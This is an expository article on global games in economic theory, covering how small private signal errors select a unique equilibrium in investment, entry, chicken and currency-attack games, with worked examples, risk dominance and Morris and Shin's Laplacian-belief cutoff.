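# Global games: when private signals select a unique equilibrium, under strategic complements and strategic substitutes

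## Games with several equilibria and what private signals change

A global game is a game in which payoffs depend on an unknown number, the state, and each player privately observes it with some error. The name and the first theorem come from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, by Carlsson and van Damme (1993). They proved that with two players and two actions each, a very small error in what the players observe can leave a single equilibrium in a game that would otherwise have several. Economists have since applied the idea to currency crises, bank runs and debt pricing, where each person's best action depends on what others do.

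In most of these applications, a player has more reason to act when others act. In many other situations, a player has less reason to act when others do. A firm that enters a small market earns less if a rival enters too. A country that sends soldiers to a disputed territory may hold it easily if it goes alone, but it risks a war if its opponent also sends soldiers. It is harder to say how much of the 1993 result carries over to such cases, and two small games without any uncertainty already show the difficulty.

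### Two games with a known state

Two players choose simultaneously whether to act, and a player who does not act gets 0. In the investment game, acting means investing. A player who invests gets θ (theta, the state) if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not. In the entry game, acting means entering a market. A player who enters gets θ if the other stays out and θ − c if both enter, where c > 0 is the loss from crowding.

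| A player's own action | Investment game, other invests | Investment game, other does not | Entry game, other enters | Entry game, other stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | θ | θ − 1 | θ − c | θ |
| Do not act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that θ is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. The fact becomes common knowledge only once a student mentions it aloud.

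The usual way to predict play in such a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a concept from *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium is strict if any such change would make that player worse off. Players may also use mixed strategies, choosing their actions at random with fixed probabilities.

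In the investment game, a player should invest whatever the other does if θ is above 1, and should not invest if θ is below 0. For θ between 0 and 1 there are two strict equilibria: both invest, or neither does. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player invests with probability 1 − θ, which leaves the other indifferent. Oddly, players in this equilibrium invest less often as investment becomes more attractive. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, set such equilibria aside, citing a proof that they are unstable under a broad class of learning processes.

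In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) doubted that the players would reach the equilibrium in which both invest, even though both prefer it. They illustrated this with a bet in which a person wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. This is the investment game with θ = 0.1 and payoffs in units of $100,000. They thought that many people would hesitate to take the bet even if they could talk to the stranger first. The standard refinements of Nash equilibrium, which discard equilibria that rest on implausible behaviour, do not help choose between the equilibria here, since every strict equilibrium passes all of them.

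The entry game also has a range of states with several equilibria. If θ is below 0, staying out is best whatever the other player does, and if θ is above c, entering is. For θ between 0 and c, a player wants to enter exactly when the other stays out, so there are two strict equilibria, each with a different player entering alone. The only symmetric equilibrium is mixed, and each player enters with probability θ/c. At θ = c/2, both players enter a quarter of the time, and neither enters another quarter of the time. Each player's expected payoff in this equilibrium is 0, the same as from staying out.

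Actions are strategic complements if a player's gain from taking the higher action rises when others take it, and strategic substitutes if that gain falls. The higher action is investing in the investment game and entering in the entry game. The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1985 paper in which Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer asked whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers its competitors' marginal profits.

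Both games have several equilibria. In the investment game, the players are unsure which common action to take, and a rule that treats them identically, such as "invest if θ is large enough", could settle this. In the entry game, they are unsure which of them will enter. A rule that treats them identically can't pick one of the two strict equilibria, because nothing distinguishes the players. Each player also prefers the equilibrium in which they are the one who enters.

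Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, make a similar division in a model of international conflict. They separate "coordination types", who want to match their opponent, from "opportunistic types", who want to do the opposite. Two opportunistic types play a game of chicken, and the entry game is a special case of it. Baliga and Sjöström apply risk dominance to chicken, a criterion that favours the equilibrium more robust to doubt about the other player's choice. In the risk-dominant equilibrium, the more hostile player attacks and the less hostile one backs down. If the two are equally hostile, the criterion selects neither equilibrium.

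Reversing the order of one player's actions turns the two-player entry game into a game of complements, a standard trick that Vives and Vravosinos describe. "Enter" becomes the higher action for one player and "stay out" the higher action for the other. This does not work with three identical players, because at least two of them would have their actions in the same order, and those actions would still be substitutes. Even with two players, the reordering causes a problem when θ is uncertain, because a high θ then pushes one player towards the higher action and the other towards the lower one. The main theorems on global games require the state to push all players the same way.

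The number of players also matters. In a very large population of identical players, each too small to affect the total, let l be the share who act. The gain from investing is then θ − 1 + l and the gain from entering is θ − cl. Karp, Lee and Mason (2003), in *A Global Game with Strategic Substitutes and Complements*, point out that pure substitutes give a unique equilibrium here as long as θ is common knowledge, because the gain from entering falls as l rises and so equals zero at only one share, θ/c. With θ = 0.3 and c = 1, 30% of the population enter. If 40% entered, each entrant would lose 0.1 and some would leave, while if 20% entered, an outsider could gain 0.1 by entering.

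The investment game with θ = 0.3 does not correct itself in this way. It has one equilibrium in which everyone invests and another in which nobody does. When 70% of players invest, all players are indifferent, but if a few more join, the rest prefer to invest too.

In a large population, equilibrium therefore determines how many people enter but not how many invest. It does not determine which individuals enter, unless each randomises by entering with probability θ/c. Private information might determine the total under complements. Under substitutes, where the total is already determined, it might instead determine which players enter.

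### Private signals

Now suppose that nobody observes θ exactly. Each player i receives a private signal xᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where the errors εᵢ are independent across players. Everyone knows how the signals arise, but each player sees only their own. The result is a Bayesian game, also called a game of incomplete information, which John Harsanyi showed how to analyse in the late 1960s. A strategy assigns an action to every signal the player might receive. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is best at every signal, given the others' strategies and the player's beliefs about θ and the others' signals.

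Morris and Shin (2000) work through the investment game in *Global Games*, assuming that signal errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and that players initially regard every value of θ as equally likely. A player who sees the signal x then expects θ to be x, with a standard deviation of σ. The player also expects the opponent's signal to be x, but with less certainty. The standard deviation is √2σ, about 1.4 times as large, because the opponent's error adds to the player's own.

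Uncertainty grows with each level of beliefs about beliefs. Suppose that errors never exceed 0.05 in size and that a player in the investment game sees 0.6. The player knows that θ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, well inside the range where both equilibria exist. But the opponent's signal could be as low as 0.5, and an opponent with that signal would think θ could be as low as 0.45. Each further level of "what the other thinks I think" lowers the bound by another 0.1. At the seventh level it falls to −0.05, where investing is a mistake whatever the other player does. Both players may therefore know that θ is positive without this being common knowledge. With smaller errors, it takes more levels for the bound to fall below zero, but it still does.

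That chain ends at dominance regions, which are sets of states in which one action is best whatever the others do. The investment game has one below 0 and another above 1, and the entry game has one below 0 and another above c. The state may rarely fall in these regions, but without them noise would not select a unique equilibrium. If everyone knew that θ lay between 0.2 and 0.8, investing at every signal and never investing would both be equilibria of the investment game, however large or small the errors in the signals.

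Most of the literature looks for equilibria in threshold strategies, where a player takes the higher action exactly when the signal exceeds a fixed cutoff. (Morris and Shin call these switching strategies.) Threshold strategies are natural under complements. If the other players use cutoffs, a player with a higher signal expects both a higher θ and more investment by others, and both are reasons to invest.

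Under substitutes the two effects conflict. A higher signal still suggests that the market is better, but also that more rivals have received good signals and will enter. If signals are accurate and crowding hurts profits badly, the second effect can outweigh the first, and a player with a better signal may have less reason to enter. Baliga and Sjöström find a similar effect in the game of chicken, where a very hostile player may be more inclined to hold back than a milder one if the two sides' hostility is closely correlated and war is very damaging. The best reply to a threshold strategy may therefore not be a threshold strategy.

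### Three meanings of "unique"

The claim that a global game has a unique outcome can mean different things, and one meaning depends on iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy gives a higher expected payoff whatever the opponents do. The procedure first deletes all such strategies for every player. Some of the remaining strategies may then be dominated, because they were only worth playing against strategies that have been deleted. The procedure deletes those too, and repeats.

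A variant of the two games shows how iterated deletion of dominated strategies works. Suppose the state is 1.2 for Ann and 0.4 for Bob, both know this, and c = 1. In the investment game, Ann invests whatever Bob does. Knowing this, Bob does best to invest too. In the entry game, Ann enters whatever Bob does, so Bob does best to stay out. Two rounds of deletion solve either game. If the state were 0.4 for both players, no strategy would be dominated in either game, so deletion could not start. With private signals, it can start in the dominance regions, and the proof of the 1993 theorem builds on this.

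A game is dominance solvable if iterated deletion of dominated strategies leaves each player with one strategy, except that a player exactly at a cutoff may choose either action. This is the strongest of the three uniqueness claims because it assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies and expect others to do so, at every level of reasoning. A weaker claim is that the game has only one Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The third claim is that there is only one equilibrium in which all players use threshold strategies, which leaves open whether there are equilibria of other forms.

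A dominance-solvable game has at most one equilibrium. Each equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the other players' equilibrium strategies, so none can be deleted first, and therefore none is ever deleted. The converse does not hold. In the large-population entry game with θ known and between 0 and c, the share of entrants has only one equilibrium value, but deletion removes no strategies, because entering is best for a player who expects nobody else to enter and staying out is best for one who expects everyone else to enter.

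The number of threshold equilibria also doesn't determine the total number of equilibria. Karp and colleagues study a bar that is more fun with some company but unpleasant when packed. If crowding is bad enough and signals are accurate enough, their model has an equilibrium, but none in threshold strategies. Morris and Shin relax the assumption of complements and require only that the gain from acting change sign at most once, from negative to positive, as more people act. With a restriction on the noise, they prove that there is exactly one symmetric threshold equilibrium, but they note that ruling out all other equilibria takes further arguments.

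Under full complements, if one of the three claims holds, so do the other two. Yildiz gives the theorem behind this in the MIT lecture notes *Global Games*. It applies when a player's gain from the higher action rises with the others' actions and with the player's own signal, and when a higher signal leads the player to expect higher signals among the others. Every strategy that survives repeated deletion of dominated strategies then lies between a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and with two actions both of these are threshold equilibria. If there is only one threshold equilibrium, the lowest and the highest coincide, so no other strategy survives and the game is dominance solvable.

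Under strategic substitutes, a unique threshold equilibrium does not imply that the game is dominance solvable. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Notes on Strategic Substitutes and Complements in Global Games*, compare the conditions for these two properties in a large population where each player's own signal determines the direct payoff from acting. The conditions are the same for complements, but for substitutes the condition for a unique threshold equilibrium is weaker. Suppose the signals have standard deviation σ and players start with practically no information about θ. By Morris and Shin's formulas, a unique threshold equilibrium exists under substitutes as long as the strength of the crowding effect is below about 3.5σ, but iterated deletion of dominated strategies solves the game only up to half that, about 1.8σ. Between those values, players cannot be sure of reaching the equilibrium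 by reasoning only about what others might sensibly do.

Many papers also consider only symmetric equilibria, in which all players use the same strategy. This restriction is harmless in a symmetric game of complements because, as Vives and Vravosinos note, the lowest and highest equilibria are themselves symmetric. With substitutes, it can exclude the equilibria of interest. For example, the two-player entry game with a known state between 0 and c has only one symmetric equilibrium, which is mixed, but it also has two strict equilibria in which one player enters and the other stays out.

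## The 1993 theorem for two players with two actions

Four years before the theorem was published, Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, gave an example in which almost common knowledge leads to very different play from common knowledge. Two players face one of two coordination games, and only one of them learns which. In the rarer game, both gain if they switch together to a new action, but a player who switches alone loses more than that gain. When the rarer game occurs, the informed player's computer sends a message, the other computer automatically confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small probability of being lost. If the informed player plays the old action in the common game, then in equilibrium neither player switches in the rarer one, however many messages get through. A player who gets no reply can't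 tell whether the last message was lost or the reply to it was. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, which would leave the other player one step behind in the exchange. A player who has received nothing does not switch, so a player who has received one message does not risk switching either, and the same reasoning applies to each further message.

### The model and the theorem

Carlsson and van Damme use small observation errors instead of lost messages. A game with two players and two actions has eight payoffs, one for each player in each of the four outcomes. In the general version that Morris and Shin describe, the state is the list of these eight numbers, and each player observes all eight with some error. The state can also be a single number on which the payoffs depend, as in the investment game.

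Yildiz states the assumptions precisely. The payoffs are continuously differentiable functions of the state, with bounded derivatives. The players' common prior about the state has a strictly positive, bounded and continuously differentiable density. Player i observes xᵢ = θ + σηᵢ, where σ sets the size of the errors. The pair (η₁, η₂) is bounded, independent of the state, and has a continuous joint density. The two errors may be correlated, and one player may observe the state more accurately than the other.

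The theorem also uses risk dominance, a criterion from Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. Suppose a game has two strict equilibria, (A, A) and (B, B), where A stands for each player's action in the first equilibrium and need not be the same action for both. Let pᵢ be the probability of the other player choosing A that makes player i indifferent between A and B. If pᵢ is low, player i is willing to play A even when player i thinks the other player will probably choose B. The equilibrium (A, A) risk-dominates (B, B) if p₁ + p₂ < 1, and (B, B) risk-dominates (A, A) if the sum is above 1.

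In Harsanyi and Selten's own definition, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses that the two players would suffer if each deviated alone. Oyama (2024), in the lecture slides *Global Games*, shows that this is equivalent to comparing p₁ + p₂ with 1. After a suitable rescaling of payoffs, player i loses 1 − pᵢ by deviating alone from (A, A) and pᵢ by deviating alone from (B, B). The product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) is larger than p₁p₂ exactly when p₁ + p₂ < 1. In the investment game, each player is indifferent when the other invests with probability 1 − θ, so investing is risk dominant when θ is above 1/2.

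Suppose that a player observes a signal x, and that a continuous path of possible states leads from x to a state where A is strictly dominant for at least one player. Suppose also that (A, A) is a strict equilibrium at every state on the path, and that it risk-dominates (B, B) wherever (B, B) is also a strict equilibrium. Then, if σ is small enough, A is the only action at x that survives repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies.

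How small σ must be can depend on x. With a general prior and a given σ, both actions may survive for a band of signals near the point where risk dominance switches from one equilibrium to the other. The width of this band goes to zero as σ does. The selected equilibrium does not depend on the shape of the prior or the distribution of the errors.

### Deleting strategies in the investment game

The investment game with normally distributed errors illustrates the deletion. Normal errors are unbounded, so the game does not quite fit the assumptions above, but Morris and Shin solve it directly. They use a flat prior, under which every value of θ is equally likely. This prior has infinite total mass, but a player's beliefs after seeing a signal still form an ordinary probability distribution. As before, for a player who sees x, both θ and the opponent's signal have mean x, and the opponent's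 signal has standard deviation √2σ.

Suppose the opponent invests only above a cutoff k. The player then thinks that the opponent will stay out with probability Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Investing pays θ, less 1 if the opponent stays out, so the expected gain from investing is

x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

The gain rises with x. It is negative at x = 0 and positive at x = 1, so it equals zero at exactly one signal. Call that signal b(k). It is the solution of

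x = Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

The best reply to an opponent with cutoff k is to invest when the player's own signal is above b(k). The gain from investing falls as k rises, so b(k) increases with k, and a more cautious opponent makes the player more cautious. A cutoff that is its own best reply must satisfy k = Φ(0) = 1/2, so the only symmetric threshold equilibrium has a cutoff of 1/2 for every σ.

Deletion rules out every other strategy. Let bⁿ(k) be the result of applying b n times to k, with b⁰(k) = k. After n rounds of deletion, a surviving strategy never invests below bⁿ⁻¹(0) and always invests above bⁿ⁻¹(1). The proof is by induction. In the first round, a player with a signal below 0 expects θ to be negative, so does not invest, whatever the opponent does, and a player with a signal above 1 always invests.

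Now suppose the claim holds after n rounds. The most encouraging opponent still possible invests at every signal above bⁿ⁻¹(0). Even against this opponent, investing loses money at signals below b(bⁿ⁻¹(0)) = bⁿ(0). Any other surviving opponent invests less often, which makes investing even less attractive, so the next round deletes every strategy that invests at some signal below bⁿ(0). By the same argument, applied to the most discouraging opponent still possible, the round also deletes every strategy that fails to invest at some signal above bⁿ(1).

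The lower bound rises at each step, because b(0) is above 0 and b is increasing. It can't pass 1/2, because b(1/2) = 1/2. It therefore converges, and since b is continuous, the limit must satisfy b(k) = k, which holds only at 1/2. The upper bound falls to the same point.

With σ = 0.5, b(0) is the solution of x = Φ(−1.414x), which is about 0.324. Setting k = 0.324 gives b(k) = 0.437, and the next step gives 0.477. The table compares these bounds with those for σ = 0.05.

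| Times b is applied | Lower bound, σ = 0.5 | Upper bound, σ = 0.5 | Lower bound, σ = 0.05 | Upper bound, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Smaller errors make the process slower. The lower bound comes within 0.025 of 1/2 after three steps when σ = 0.5, but only after eighteen when σ = 0.05. The prediction therefore relies on more rounds of players reasoning about each other's reasoning when they are better informed.

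Players may also reach the cutoff by adjusting over time. *Inertial Coordination Games* (2024) finds such a case in a dynamic model when players receive one informative private signal at the start and none afterwards. The critical state then follows the same path as repeated best replies in the two-player game with normal signals.

In equilibrium, a player invests with probability Φ((θ − 1/2)/σ) when the state is θ. With σ = 0.05 and θ = 0.6, each player invests with probability 0.98, and the two choose the same action about 96% of the time. At θ = 1/2, they choose different actions half the time. As σ shrinks, so does the range of states in which they often choose different actions.

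When θ is between 0 and 1/2, both players would be better off if both invested, but for small σ neither does. In the $10,000 bet, which corresponds to θ = 0.1, both players decline. Harsanyi and Selten would have selected the equilibrium in which both invest. As van Damme and Carlsson point out, Harsanyi and Selten ranked an equilibrium that is better for everyone above one that is merely risk dominant, even though they knew that the justification for this ranking was questionable.

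Announcing their signals before choosing could help the two players reach the efficient outcome. Morris and Shin, following work by Baliga and Morris, study this in a game where a player also receives a small payoff δ whenever the other invests. If δ is zero or negative, there is an efficient equilibrium in which both announce their signals truthfully and invest whenever their combined estimate of θ is above −δ. If δ is positive, a player who does not intend to invest still gains by persuading the other to invest, so no equilibrium with truthful announcements is efficient.

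### Why very small errors are enough

An error in the third decimal place can change the outcome of a game in which both players know that θ is close to 0.3, because of what a player believes at the edge of the region that deletion has already settled. Suppose that nobody with a signal below 0.2 invests, and consider a player whose signal is exactly 0.2. This player thinks that the opponent's signal is equally likely to be lower or higher, so there is at least a one-half chance that the opponent stays out. Investing therefore yields at most 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Investing still loses at signals slightly above 0.2, so a player with such a signal stays out too, and the edge moves up.

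The probability of one half at the edge does not depend on σ. Smaller errors only shorten the distance over which the loss turns into a gain, which makes each step shorter. If σ is zero, a player who sees 0.2 knows that the opponent also sees 0.2, so deletion stops at the edge of the dominance region and both equilibria remain.

Economists call this process contagion because behaviour in a dominance region spreads to neighbouring signals and then to distant ones. Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate it with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or leave to chase hares alone. Suppose each hunter estimates the number of hares in the forest with a small error, and the stag hunt succeeds only if everyone takes part. A hunter with a very high estimate leaves. One with a slightly lower estimate thinks that another hunter's may be high enough to make him leave, and so leaves too.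 The same reasoning can extend to much lower estimates. Van Damme and Carlsson describe the dominance regions as having a "remote influence" on what players do elsewhere, and note a similar effect in Rubinstein's game.

Small doubts about the other player do not always have this effect. In van Damme and Carlsson's variant of the story, each hunter may independently run into a hare, with a small probability e. A hunter who meets one always leaves the hunt. A hunter who does not gets x from leaving, 1 from a successful stag hunt and 0 from a failed one. With two hunters, cooperation is an equilibrium as long as 1 − e is at least x. If e = 0.01, they can still cooperate when x = 0.9, although this is the same dilemma as the $10,000 bet. Each hunter's doubt about the other stays at 1%, because meeting no hare reveals nothing about the other hunter's luck. In the global game, both players receive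 private signals of the same state, and a player near the edge is very unsure which side of it the other is on.

Van Damme and Carlsson think the choice between independent and correlated uncertainty depends on the situation. This limits the theorem's use as a general argument for risk dominance, since both equilibria can survive a small disturbance of a different kind.

The argument also relies on the flat prior, under which a player cannot infer from a signal whether it is higher or lower than the opponent's. Other smooth priors come close to this when σ is small, because a player then considers only a narrow range of states possible, and the prior is almost constant over that range. But the prior has to stay fixed while the errors shrink. Yildiz uses a normal prior with mean y and standard deviation τ, and shows that if τ shrinks as well, with σ roughly proportional to τ², the cutoff can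 end up anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on y.

### How beliefs lead to risk dominance

In a symmetric game, the players share a cutoff, and each gives probability one half to the other being above it. When payoffs differ between players, their cutoffs usually differ too, and so do their beliefs at the cutoffs. Carlsson and van Damme found a simple relation between these beliefs. Write F₁(x₂|x₁) for the probability, according to player 1 with signal x₁, that player 2's signal is at most x₂. Define F₂(x₁|x₂) in the same way for player 2. With a flat prior,

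F₁(x₂|x₁) + F₂(x₁|x₂) = 1.

To see why, let D be player 2's error minus player 1's error, which is also player 2's signal minus player 1's. Under a flat prior, neither player's signal is informative about D, so both hold the same beliefs about it. Given player 1's signal x₁, player 2's signal is at most x₂ exactly when D is at most x₂ − x₁. Given player 2's signal x₂, player 1's signal is at most x₁ exactly when D is at least x₂ − x₁. At least one of these conditions on D must hold, and both hold only if D equals x₂ − x₁, which has probability zero. If σ = 0.5 and the errors are normal, a player with signal 0.6 assigns probability 39% to the opponent's signal being at most 0.4, and a player with signal 0.4 assigns probability 61% to the opponent's signal being at most 0.6.

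*Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) uses an approximate version for other priors, in which small enough errors bring the sum as close to 1 as desired.

This relation links contagion to risk dominance. Suppose that, after some rounds of deletion, player 1 chooses A above some signal ξ₁ and player 2 chooses A above ξ₂. At ξ₁, player 1 assigns probability at least 1 − F₁(ξ₂|ξ₁) to player 2 choosing A. At ξ₂, player 2 assigns probability at least 1 − F₂(ξ₁|ξ₂) to player 1 choosing A. These two lower bounds add up to 1. If p₁ + p₂ is less than 1, at least one bound exceeds that player's indifference point pᵢ. That player strictly prefers A, even at slightly lower signals, so deletion can continue. It can stop only where p₁ + p₂ = 1, which is where (A, A) ceases to be risk dominant.

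Suppose Ann has the usual payoffs of the investment game but Bob gets θ − 3 if he invests alone. Ann is indifferent if Bob invests with probability 1 − θ, and Bob is indifferent if Ann invests with probability 1 − θ/3. These probabilities add up to 1 at θ = 3/4, so for small σ both players have cutoffs near 3/4. Bob's greater risk makes Ann more cautious too, since her cutoff would be 1/2 against an opponent with the same payoffs as hers.

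At her cutoff, Ann thinks that Bob will invest with probability 1/4, while Bob at his cutoff thinks that Ann will invest with probability 3/4. With normal errors, Bob's cutoff must therefore be about 0.95σ higher than Ann's. This gap disappears as σ goes to zero, but their beliefs at the cutoffs stay the same.

The payoffs in all these calculations measure utility, and using sums of money instead may change which equilibrium is risk dominant. *Playing it Safe* (2023) has an example equivalent to the following game, with payoffs in money. Action a pays 16 if the other player also chooses it and 0 otherwise, while action b pays either 7 or 8. Against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action, a pays 8 on average and b pays 7.5, so the equilibrium in which both choose a is risk dominant. If the players' utility is the square root of the money they receive, a gives an expected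 utility of 2 and b gives about 2.74, so the equilibrium in which both choose b becomes risk dominant. Predicting the outcome of a global game therefore requires some knowledge of how the players feel about risk.

### Chicken, and games where neither equilibrium wins

The theorem does not assume that actions are complements. If a game with two players and two actions has two strict equilibria, each player prefers their action in either equilibrium when the other plays their part in it, whatever the actions are called. Morris and Shin say that such games automatically have complementarities. Chicken is one of these games. The theorem also does not require a higher state to push both players towards a higher action, a condition that can fail when one player's actions are reordered.

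In Baliga and Sjöström's version of chicken, player i has a hostility level hᵢ between 0 and some limit m. In one equilibrium, player 1 attacks and player 2 backs down. Player 1 is willing to attack if player 2 backs down with probability at least 1 − h₁/m, and player 2 is willing to back down if player 1 attacks with probability at least h₂/m. These two thresholds sum to less than 1 exactly when h₁ exceeds h₂, which is why the more hostile player attacks in the risk-dominant equilibrium. In Baliga and Sjöström's stag hunt, where each player wants to match the other, risk dominance depends on the sum of the hostility levels instead of on which is larger.

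To apply the theorem, let the state be the pair (h₁, h₂), and let each player observe both numbers with small errors. Suppose m = 1, h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 0.5. A path that raises h₁ above 1 while keeping h₂ at 0.5 leads to states where player 1 attacks whatever player 2 does. Player 1 is more hostile than player 2 at every point on this path. When errors are small enough, deletion therefore leaves player 1 attacking and player 2 backing down, provided the prior allows for such extreme states. Swapping the two hostility levels reverses the players' roles.

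A path needs a dominance region at only one end. Hoffmann and Sabarwal extend the argument to more players and actions with a stricter condition called p-dominance. They also use a single dominance region, and they require dominance for all players but one, which means one player in a two-player game.

If h₁ = h₂, the theorem does not select an equilibrium. The two indifference probabilities add up to exactly 1, so both players can be indifferent at the edge of the settled region, and deletion may stop there. In a model where hostility levels vary separately, exact equality is rare, but if the levels differ only slightly, the errors must be even smaller. In the entry game with identical firms, equality always holds because both firms' payoffs depend on the same θ in the same way. For every θ between 0 and c, the two indifference probabilities are 1 − θ/c and θ/c, so neither firm's equilibrium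 is ever risk dominant, however accurately the firms observe the market.

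## Many players whose actions reinforce each other, 1998 to 2003

The 1993 theorem covers two players, but a currency crisis involves thousands. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) extends the argument to a large population of speculators who can attack a fixed exchange rate.

### The currency-attack model

A government that pegs its currency promises to hold the price fixed, and buys the currency when others sell. If speculators sell enough of it, the defence becomes so expensive that the government lets the price fall, and the speculators profit. In earlier models, such crises came from self-fulfilling beliefs, because speculators attacked only if they expected others to attack.

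Morris and Shin had two complaints about these models. First, they do not explain why an attack happens when it does. The currencies of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism had been vulnerable for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. Second, they are little help with policy. A tax on currency trades might make crises rarer, but a model that doesn't explain beliefs can't show whether it would.

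In Morris and Shin's model, the state θ measures the strength of the economy and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each speculator is too small to affect the outcome alone. A speculator who stays out gets 0. One who attacks pays a cost t to sell one unit of the currency short, betting that its price will fall. If the government abandons the peg, the attacker gains R(θ) − t, where R(θ) is the fall in the price. If the government defends the peg, the attacker loses t. The price falls less when the economy is stronger, so R decreases with θ.

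The government moves last, after observing θ and the share of speculators who attack. Defending the peg costs more when more speculators attack and less when the economy is stronger. The government therefore abandons the peg if the share of attackers reaches a critical level a(θ), which is zero at the lowest values of θ and then rises with θ.

Suppose that R(θ) = 1 − θ, t = 0.24, and a(θ) = θ − 0.2 for θ above 0.2. Below 0.2, the government abandons the peg even if nobody attacks. Above 0.76, the price would fall by less than the cost of attacking, so nobody attacks. Morris and Shin call the currency "ripe for attack" between these values. If θ is common knowledge and lies in this range, everyone attacking is an equilibrium, and so is nobody attacking.

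Now let each speculator see only a private signal, drawn uniformly from the interval between θ − ε and θ + ε for some small ε. Morris and Shin proved that there is then a single critical state θ*. In every equilibrium, the government abandons the peg exactly when θ is at or below θ*, and speculators attack exactly when their signals are below a cutoff x*. (This is a threshold strategy if staying out counts as the higher action.)

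Their proof compares an arbitrary equilibrium with threshold strategies. Let x₁ be the lowest signal at which some speculators stay out. Attacking can't be profitable at x₁, and it would be no more profitable if speculators attacked only below x₁, because there would be no more attackers than before. When all speculators share a cutoff, the payoff from attacking at the cutoff falls as the cutoff rises and equals zero only at x*. So x₁ must be at least x*. By the same reasoning, the highest signal at which anyone attacks is at most x*, which leaves only one possible equilibrium. Heinemann and Illing later obtained the result for a broader class of signal distributions in *Speculative attacks*, using iterated deletion of dominated strategies.

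Beliefs still matter in this equilibrium. When θ is above 0.2 but below θ*, the peg would survive if nobody attacked, but speculators attack because they expect others to. Unlike in the earlier models, the state of the economy determines what they expect, and a crisis is the only equilibrium outcome.

### The belief of a player at the cutoff

The cutoff in such a game depends on how many others a player at the cutoff expects to act. Suppose there is a large population of identical players. Acting yields θ + f(l), where l is the share who act, and not acting yields 0. Under complements, f increases with l. Each player sees x = θ + σε, where the errors ε are independent, have mean zero and follow a continuous distribution function G. The prior on θ is flat.

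Suppose that everyone acts above a cutoff k, and take a player whose signal is exactly k. Write e for this player's own error, so that θ = k − σe. Another player with error e′ sees

θ + σe′ = k + σ(e′ − e),

which is above k exactly when e′ is larger than e. The share of players who act is therefore the share whose errors are larger than e, or 1 − G(e). Under a flat prior, the signal k reveals nothing about e, so the player regards e as a random draw from G. The share 1 − G(e) is at most z exactly when e is among the largest fraction z of errors, and this has probability z. Since that holds for every z between 0 and 1, the player considers every share equally likely.

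A player at the cutoff considers their signal equally likely to have any rank in the population. The resulting uniform belief about participation does not depend on σ or on the shape of G. Morris and Shin call this belief Laplacian, after Laplace's suggestion that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should treat them all as equally likely.

The expected gain at the cutoff is thus k plus the average of f over all shares from 0 to 1. A player at an equilibrium cutoff must be indifferent, so

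x* = −∫₀¹ f(l) dl.

Only a player whose signal is at the cutoff holds a uniform belief about the share who act, and someone far above it expects almost everyone to act. But under complements the gain from acting rises with a player's own signal and falls as the others' cutoff rises. Iterated deletion therefore works as it did in the two-player investment game, and the bounds converge to x* from both sides. If the gain is some other function π(l, θ) that increases with both the share l and the state θ, the cutoff for very accurate signals is the state at which the average of π over all shares equals zero. Morris and Shin show that this also holds with other smooth priors, if σ is small and the prior stays fixed.

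As a linear example, suppose that joining a payment network costs 1 and is worth θ + 0.6l to each member. Then f(l) = 0.6l − 1, which averages 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so players join when their signals are above 0.7. This cutoff is the midpoint of the range from 0.4 to 1, where there would be several equilibria if θ were common knowledge. Everyone would gain if all players joined at any θ above 0.4, but when signals are accurate, almost nobody joins until θ is close to 0.7.

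With normal errors and σ = 0.05, 16% of the population join at θ = 0.65 and 84% at θ = 0.75. In a large population the state determines this share exactly, whereas in a two-player game the number who join at a given θ is random.

In smaller groups too, a player at the cutoff considers every possible number of others who act equally likely, from 0 to n − 1 in a group of n. Morris and Shin give an example with three players in which acting yields θ if both others act, θ − z if one does, and θ − 1 if neither does. These three payoffs average zero at θ = (1 + z)/3, so that is the cutoff.

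The rule also means that people could play the equilibrium without the many rounds of reasoning about each other that the deletion argument uses. Morris and Shin describe a player who estimates θ from the signal, assumes every participation rate is equally likely, and picks the better action. This player's belief about participation is wrong at most signals, but the action is always the equilibrium one.

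### Two uses of the uniform belief

Morris and Shin's 1998 paper contained a mistake about this belief. They argued that, when signals are very accurate, a speculator at the cutoff thinks the government equally likely to abandon the peg or defend it. Attacking then breaks even when R(θ*)/2 = t. Heinemann (2000), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, a comment with the same title, corrected the formula. A speculator at the cutoff considers every share of attackers equally likely, so the share reaches a(θ) with probability 1 − a(θ). The critical state therefore solves

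(1 − a(θ*))R(θ*) = t.

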